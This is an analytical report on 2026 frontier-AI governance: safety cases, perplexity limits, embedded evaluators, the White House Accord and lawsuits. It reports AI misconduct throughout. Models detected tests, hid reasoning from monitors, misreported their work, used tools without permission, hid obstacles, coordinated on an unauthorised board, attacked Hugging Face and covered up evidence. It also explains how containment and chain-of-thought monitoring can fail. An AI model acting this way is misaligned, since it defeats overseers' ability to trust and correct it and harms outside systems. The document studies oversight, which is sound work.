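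Rodriguez claims that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She gives two reasons for their doubt. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to ordinary use. It also wrote a much shorter chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez does not name the testers or quote what they told the company, so her account alone does not establish that the exchange took place.

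OpenAI's later findings make the technical part of her account plausible. According to the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. If Rodriguez is right about the testers, they had told OpenAI that the evidence was inconclusive, not that the model was dangerous. A company that releases a model on inconclusive evidence puts the burden of proof on those who fear it, whereas the biologists who halted recombinant DNA research took that burden on themselves.

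### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the passages in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it would go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this model was separate from those covered by the September pause.

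Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. That may well be true, but it makes the decision weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave under greater pressure. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel the model. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted. OpenAI also kept the underlying base model, the product of pretraining, and planned to use it for further reinforcement learning. It had stopped at release, the fourth decision point, but continued with training, the second.

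OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so OpenAI seems to have reversed much of the decline. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault similar to one that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

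### A safety case before training

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before they start frontier reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the use is a single training run, and the developer would have to explain why it won't cause serious harm even though nobody yet knows exactly how the trained model will behave.

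The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts to the argument. The first is that training will not teach the model to misbehave. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn rewards by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test, which makes them more likely to cheat again. Developers would therefore check the training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit them, and track how often the model recognises a test, stopping the run if that rate passed a set threshold. The automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, because the model could then learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors could no longer rely on it as evidence.

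The second part is containment. The developer has to show that a misbehaving model can't get out, partly by letting partially trained frontier models attack the environment and fixing any weaknesses they find. The last part is monitoring. Developers would keep records that an agent cannot alter, look for harmful actions as they occur, and alert a person on duty. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training") adds that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to produce training data or grade other models, so that they can remove its influence and avoid passing its flaws to a successor.

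The same change in a model can weaken all three layers at once, because a capable model that wants to escape will look for holes in the containment and also try to hide from the monitors. The September tests found holes in the containment. The case would be very strong if the layers failed independently, since layers that each failed in one dangerous run out of ten would all fail together in only one out of 1,000. Because their failures can be connected, the case would have to include an argument about how, and there is no agreed way to make one. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

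Several senior managers, including the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, would judge the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any accident, partly through their performance reviews. This would create some accountability, but the company itself would impose the consequences.

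Giving each manager a veto makes it harder to approve a dangerous run. If three managers would each wrongly approve such a run 30% of the time, and they judged independently, all three would approve it 2.7% of the time. But these managers read the same internal evidence, own shares in the same company and work for the same chief executive. If half of their error were shared, as in the example of the flu laboratories, they would approve a dangerous run about 15% of the time. An outside reviewer with a veto would reduce that shared error, but the proposal does not include one.

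OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which begins after pretraining has produced a base model. Developers can examine that model, which makes the safety case easier to write, but the guidelines don't cover pretraining itself. In November, Pachocki proposed a way to cover it.

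### Perplexity as a limit on pretraining

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki argued that companies should agree on limits based on how well their models predict text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a large body of text it did not see in training, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions.

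Suppose a model gives the correct next token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 on three occasions. Its log-perplexity is

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92

Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.5. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code, the text the company now relies on most to measure progress. The middle column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

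| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Reason usefully in written steps |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The differences look small, but Pachocki thinks that important new abilities come mainly from improvement on this measure. He worries about a feedback loop in which AI gets good enough at pretraining research to find a rapid series of improvements, as it recently did in mathematics. He thinks this could happen as soon as 2027, and that alignment research probably won't move fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. So far he attributes OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 mostly to earlier research and investment in computing, and less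 to automation.

A company could apply a perplexity limit during pretraining by watching perplexity fall and stopping at a chosen value, whereas tests of hacking or biology need a finished model. Companies can also forecast perplexity. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes closely predicting the model's final score from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. A regulator could therefore refuse permission for a run before it began, which is difficult with measures of danger. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks a perplexity limit would also work better than a limit on computing power, because companies keep learning to get more from the same chips.

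The most serious objection, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from reinforcement learning and from teaching models to reason at length. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

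Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the lowest score were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about a sixth, so the advance could be large or modest. No one predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so setting a limit at 0.70 would mean guessing what models with lower scores could do.

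Comparing companies' scores is also difficult because they divide text into different tokens and train on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the idea but raised this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Microsoft could publish a comparable score of 0.819 because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") notes that most outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from private code.

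A binding limit would also reverse the companies' incentives. Companies can now boast about a low score, but under a limit, a company that wanted to continue would prefer a high one. It could raise its score by training on less of the kind of text used in the test while improving the model in other areas. Whoever ran the test would therefore have to choose the text, keep it secret and change it often.

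### Monitorability as the first test

Altman and Brockman adopted the idea eight days later. They want a series of capability thresholds, measured by perplexity and other evaluations, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. For the first threshold, they propose to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably people or automated monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat before it does so.

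Whether a company can see what its model did is a sensible first test, since safety reviews, automatic pauses and accident investigations all depend on it. The newest models may be becoming less likely to pass. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explains that reading a model's chain of thought may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Pachocki suggests that companies stop at the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to this kind of monitoring. Five days before he published that suggestion, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better able to evade such monitors.

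Neither essay names a first limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose stopping there. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman give no figure. Their proposal also lacks an enforcer. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a great deal. One candidate to check compliance is a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September to set up by early 2027, but it would have to check its own founders.

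OpenAI has also said that the public should make the largest decisions. In September it wrote that whether to pursue full recursive self-improvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their promise, like Amodei's to stop if safety proves impossible, includes no test for when it applies. Neither essay commits OpenAI to stop at any particular score if its rivals refuse to stop too.

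## Evaluators and employees who can warn but not stop

If companies are to stop at agreed limits, someone outside them has to check that they do. Since October 2026, Anthropic has given a small outside team almost the same access as its own staff, and Altman has committed OpenAI to doing the same. These embedded evaluators can publish conclusions the company dislikes, but they cannot halt its work. Employees, who have been warning from inside for longer, cannot halt it either.

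### METR's team inside Anthropic

Beth Barnes started METR after working at OpenAI for three years. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she describes herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. In 2022 she decided that she could argue for safety practices more effectively from outside. For a long time, the companies gave her group only informal access. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and adds that neither company had yet formally committed to giving it access.

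Anthropic announced a formal arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question depends on them.

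The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, though the key was only for public models. To reduce the risk, the six work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

Anthropic plans three levels of access for its evaluators.

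| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval but with redactions they may challenge publicly |
| Third | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as at the second level |

METR has the third level, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

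If METR and Anthropic disagree about a risk, an incident or a company practice, METR can publish its view and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so without revealing what was cut. These terms were apparently hard to win, since Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

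METR's study of Anthropic's research speed began before the embedded arrangement and ran under looser terms that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason for the cuts was that the material could help rivals go faster, which may well fit one of the new, narrower categories for redaction too. If so, the public would again have METR's conclusions and a description of the gaps, but not enough evidence to check those conclusions.

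Redaction matters less for some questions, such as whether a paused training run has restarted. METR could confirm that the run was still paused without revealing anything about how the model works. Rivals that would slow down if they knew Anthropic had slowed down need that kind of confirmation.

Donors pay for METR's work, and Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and METR cannot do this work without Anthropic's permission. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. There is little sign of this so far, since METR said publicly that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. The pressure may be greater on a consultancy like Accenture, which can win other business from AI companies.

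The team is also small. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that those examiners come in teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A more important difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can give the bank orders.

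### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

METR's earlier investigation at OpenAI shows what evaluators with access can learn after something has gone wrong. In its report of 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR also found that the agents seemed to focus more on the test's scorer than on its answers. This matters for the repair, because a company that assumed the answers were the target might have locked those away and left the scorer exposed.

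OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the traffic in May without understanding it, so a careful reconstruction was useful, but it came late. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, report that OpenAI wiped the message board and rebuilt the service behind it, but that the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found three break-ins by Claude models, which it disclosed in July, and later a fourth. It might have found them eventually even if a rival hadn't admitted a similar failure. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony about the OpenAI incident on 30 September.

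Investigations like these depend on logs recorded before the investigator arrives. If an agent can alter those logs, even an investigator with complete access to them may reach the wrong account. METR warned on 6 October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

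### What the White House Accord asks of auditors

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement about internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company is to:

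1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. name an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

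The auditor's task is narrow. An auditor who checked only the controls would give a good report to a company with working alarms, complete records and a diligent internal team, even if the company was training a model that its own researchers considered too dangerous to build.

The accord also leaves the companies a lot of choice. It establishes no common or government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so they will help write the rules that their auditors apply. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an audit or lets the auditor stop anything. The board committee comes closest to having that power, because a determined committee could decide that the only way to fix a problem was to halt a training run.

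The accord's advantage is that it commits companies such as Meta and xAI to some outside assessment, whereas Anthropic's more demanding terms apply only to Anthropic. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Amodei has since made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for legislation.

### Grading the companies' written promises

An auditor can hold a company to its promises only if they are specific enough that the auditor can tell when the company has broken them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the written safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

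Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against industries that have managed danger for decades. But a company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
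|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including who decides | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance. Companies may need new science to measure some dangers, but they could appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor now. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, but the median score was 0%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

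Stelling and colleagues' standard for halting development requires a company to choose measurable signs of danger, state how good its safeguards must be when those signs appear, and commit to pausing development or deployment if the safeguards fall short. Most of the policies they assessed used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as a pause, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

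These grades are for written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic's 34% also dates from before it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work in 2026 that their policies did not clearly oblige them to halt, so a company with a vague policy may still stop, but nobody outside could have worked out beforehand when it would.

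Vague wording may also protect a company legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to fine a company for continuing its research if it had promised only to "consider" a pause. The fines therefore give companies another reason to make weak promises, as well as a reason to keep the ones they make.

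### What employees have changed

Employees can object earlier than any evaluator, sometimes while the company is still writing its rules. William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he recalls that the first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" level of danger. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release High or Critical models unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company agreed.

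They had less success with who decides, which the framework left to the chief executive. Saunders also saw no clear role in it for anyone outside the company. He thinks that people with vast amounts of money or power at stake should not make such decisions alone, and that even people who have worked hard to make a system safe struggle to think critically about its dangers.

He eventually resigned. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, he writes, departing employees could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, and the company kept the agreements secret from current staff. OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then pressed that person to sign away the right to tell the public or the government why. It took steps to undo the agreements after they became public and it came under internal and external pressure.

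Saunders believes that leaving is the safest default for employees who can no longer uphold their principles. Leaving protects the employee's integrity, but it may weaken the check on the company. By his account, many or all of those who had spoken up against releasing Critical models have since left OpenAI, so they will not take part when executives next discuss such a release.

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and Hubinger, who stayed, both warned the public. Hubinger has said that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Neither man's warning is known to have stopped a training run. Safety test results seem to have more effect. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its staff found specific faults in how the model behaved. A company can accept such a finding without agreeing that its whole line of research is a mistake.

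SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing or silencing employees who handle the most serious safety risks for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on what has happened to their report. This would address part of what Saunders describes. But a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, may not count as someone who handles safety risks. These protections also do not cover telling a newspaper, and they do not require anyone to halt the work when an employee reports a danger.

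### Three questions about who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues start from this gap between warning and stopping. They say that control exists only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome, and must answer for failing to do so. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

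1. Which person in the organisation has the power to refuse, and who is accountable if the work goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems produce new AI systems too quickly for people to check them?

A good answer names the person who owns the decision, gives the date the arrangement took effect, includes a number that somebody else can measure, and describes a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never stopped anything should say so. The most informative number is arguably how many decisions changed after a challenge.

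Anthropic's November delay meets some of these conditions. Amodei put his name to it, and it has a date and a minimum length of six weeks. But the company, not a named person, will decide when to resume. The delay would also need an outside observer, such as METR's team, to confirm that training had stopped.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures. The first is to record every important decision in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be undone, and the outcome would be added later. The public would see a summary that named the person who decided. A supervisor would see the full record, including the names of the objectors, which would otherwise stay private so that junior employees could object safely. The second is to give that supervisor the authority to stop the work.

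The third is a pair of published "clocks" showing how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. Suppose a company finishes a model every 45 days, and one team needs 78 days to check each, as long as METR's study took. In a year, the company would finish eight models and the team would finish checking four. Publishing both numbers would make the backlog visible, but the company would still have to choose between building more slowly and adding checkers.

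A company may use the named person as a scapegoat. A chief executive under pressure could let a subordinate sign, then blame them for a failure that many people had caused. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the named person to be senior, and the record to show everyone else's part in the decision. Later reviewers would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so someone who had disclosed the evidence and answered the objections in writing would have a defence even if things went badly. They recognise that judging by results also has a drawback, since a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. These protections are sensible, but a frightened public may not judge so carefully after a disaster.

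Capture, where a supervisor comes to depend on the company or share its outlook, is a harder problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues require checkers who are neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it, even if they work in its building. They also require objectors whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. METR meets the test on pay but depends on Anthropic for access, and a supervisor that the company appointed by contract would be in a similar position. A public authority would not need the company's permission to enter, though it could still come to share the company's outlook.

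Companies may also object that this would delay them and help their rivals. Keeping the records need not take long. If a model involved 300 recorded decisions and a senior employee spent two hours writing up each one, the total would be 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. Waiting for objections and answering them would take longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that their first step requires only publication. A company could take it alone next week, without slowing its research or revealing anything about its models' capabilities. They examined 50 older mechanisms, from referees to banking supervision, and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for the others. Because these mechanisms all survived, we can't tell from them how many first steps led nowhere, but they do show that a rule adopted by one party can grow into something larger.

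The same reply applies to the first step, which is limited because a company can publish its records and its clocks and still ignore every objection in them. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave outsiders' power to stop research for later, when a company grants it by contract or a legislature imposes it by law.

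## Lawsuits asking courts to halt AI development

Unlike an evaluator or an employee, a court can order a company to stop. In the autumn of 2026, Florida, eight other states and a group of nonprofits each asked American courts to restrict the development of AI models. The nonprofits, which asked for the most, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November. They sought an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) to prevent the companies from building anything more capable than what they already had.

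### What the San Francisco plaintiffs allege

The four plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. They make a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The law reaches beyond competition between companies because plaintiffs can use it to enforce duties found in other laws. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) lists three state policies that the plaintiffs say the companies violate: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access.

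A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. The usual example is a factory whose fumes make a town ill. The plaintiffs allege that the AI companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including their computers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

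The plaintiffs' best evidence is a series of incidents. OpenAI has admitted one of them, the Hugging Face break-in. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The complaint cites news reports for these allegations, which no court has tested yet. California law prevents developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps the plaintiffs because nobody at the companies told the agents to do these things.

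The plaintiffs also allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". This is more open to dispute. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of control problems, but objects that they treat incomplete understanding as an inability to control. Nobody can predict exactly how an aircraft or a medicine will behave either, and society allows both because people can test, monitor and limit the risks. The plaintiffs could answer that an AI system, unlike a medicine, can look for holes in the security of the laboratory testing it.

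The plaintiffs rely heavily on statements by the defendants and their leaders to show the danger of catastrophe. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors, two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a party's own statements against it. These statements would make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

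These statements are weaker proof that the danger is real or that the next model will cause a catastrophe. Altman's remark is 11 years old and does not refer to any particular system. Amodei's figure covers several ways for AI to go badly, and he also believes that companies can build it safely. A judge who accepted Amodei as an authority on the risk in ordering a halt would have to explain why he was wrong to believe that.

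### The order they want

The injunction would forbid the five companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their most advanced systems as of 12 November 2026. It would also prohibit AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. Existing products would stay on sale, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Unlike a rule that applies only at release, the order would cover new training runs and at least one kind of internal deployment.

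The order's wording would leave room for dispute. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra five days after the cut-off date. That release might have been lawful if "most advanced systems" includes models that existed only inside the company; otherwise it would probably have been a violation. If each company's limit is its own best model, a company that is behind could not catch up with what a rival already sells. The second part is also unclear. Claude "leads" research at Anthropic under human supervision, and whether that counts as AI directing research autonomously depends on how much the supervisors actually do.

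The plaintiffs have not proposed a clear test for lifting the freeze. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants it to last until "the technology is under control" and the American people have a say in its future, according to the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. This condition is about as vague as Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic cannot build AI safely.

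### What they would have to show

A court will hear a case only from someone with enough at stake, a requirement called standing. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that the practice they are challenging caused them to lose money or property. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from each company's models. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association in a case against the insurer Aetna. It held that an organisation can qualify if it spent resources countering a practice that threatened its existing mission, not counting the cost of preparing the lawsuit. The nonprofits therefore plausibly have standing, but they will need to document what they spent and why.

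**Unlawfulness.** Unauthorised access to a computer is illegal, so the incidents give the plaintiffs a starting point. But proving that a company failed to contain its agents does not by itself show that it may not build a better model. California's policy is to promote safe development, which implies that development will continue, and the companies can point out that SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, does not require a halt. Platkin's claim that it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products known to be unsafe "in any respect" is broader than he needs, and would cover cars and most medicines.

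The companies might also claim that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers their models. Character.AI, a chatbot company, made a similar argument after a teenager's mother sued it over his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected the argument and let all but one of the claims proceed, according to Dinçer (2025), in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*. The judge did not think a chatbot's output showed an intention to communicate a message. Dinçer works for an organisation that helped bring the case. The decision doesn't bind a Californian court, and it concerned harm from an existing product, so a ban on creating new models could raise different questions.

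A judge asked for an order before trial weighs how likely the plaintiffs are to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The harm the plaintiffs fear is catastrophic but uncertain. The companies' losses would be smaller but much easier to prove, since Anthropic alone has committed to huge purchases of computing power. The plaintiffs do have an advantage over the people who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, because some of the AI companies' leaders have publicly said the danger from AI is not negligible, while CERN's physicists said the danger from the collider was.

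The hardest step looks to be finding a suitable remedy that a court can supervise. Hetzscholdt considers the case for the injunction "considerably more difficult" than the case that AI has serious safety problems, because the law may not let a court suspend a whole category of technology. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported in September that lawyers were sceptical of suits to prevent an AI catastrophe.

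Courts usually try to fit an order to the wrong the plaintiffs have proved. The incidents involve agents that got out of test environments or went beyond their tasks. A judge could respond by ordering better containment, outside security checks or a ban on live internet access during training. To justify freezing all progress, the plaintiffs would have to prove that these narrower measures would fail. They have good evidence of the incidents, but for this they would have to rely on forecasts of catastrophe, which Hetzscholdt calls speculative.

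The judge would then need a way to tell whether a new model was "more capable". Existing capability indexes can disagree, and perplexity doesn't account for anything done after pretraining. A company could train a model that was better at medicine and slightly worse at programming. The court could appoint an expert to decide such cases, but that expert would in effect become the regulator of frontier AI, with no statute setting the rules.

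Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies had no immediate response. Mark Zuckerberg had already given a likely reply in August, when he wrote that it "seems inherently problematic" to think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. This is an argument against leaving AI to one or two companies, and it is less persuasive against an order that would stop all five from advancing.

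### Florida and the eight states

State attorneys general sue on behalf of the public, so they don't have to show that they lost money themselves. All nine who have sued did so mainly over ChatGPT's effect on its users, and added a demand about future models.

| Suit | Defendants | Limit on development | What would satisfy it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, motion of 28 September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without independent safeguards | Approval by an independent third party | Pending in mid-November |
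| Eight states, separate suits of 14 October | OpenAI | No models that can improve themselves | Showing that they are aligned with human values | Allegations unproven when reported in October |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Five companies | No systems more capable than on that date, and no autonomous AI-directed AI research | No clear test | Just filed in mid-November |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June after his office examined the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. He alleges violations that include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting. In September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according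 to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The injunction would also cover five matters concerning the product, such as offering ChatGPT to minors and claiming that it is safe and accurate.

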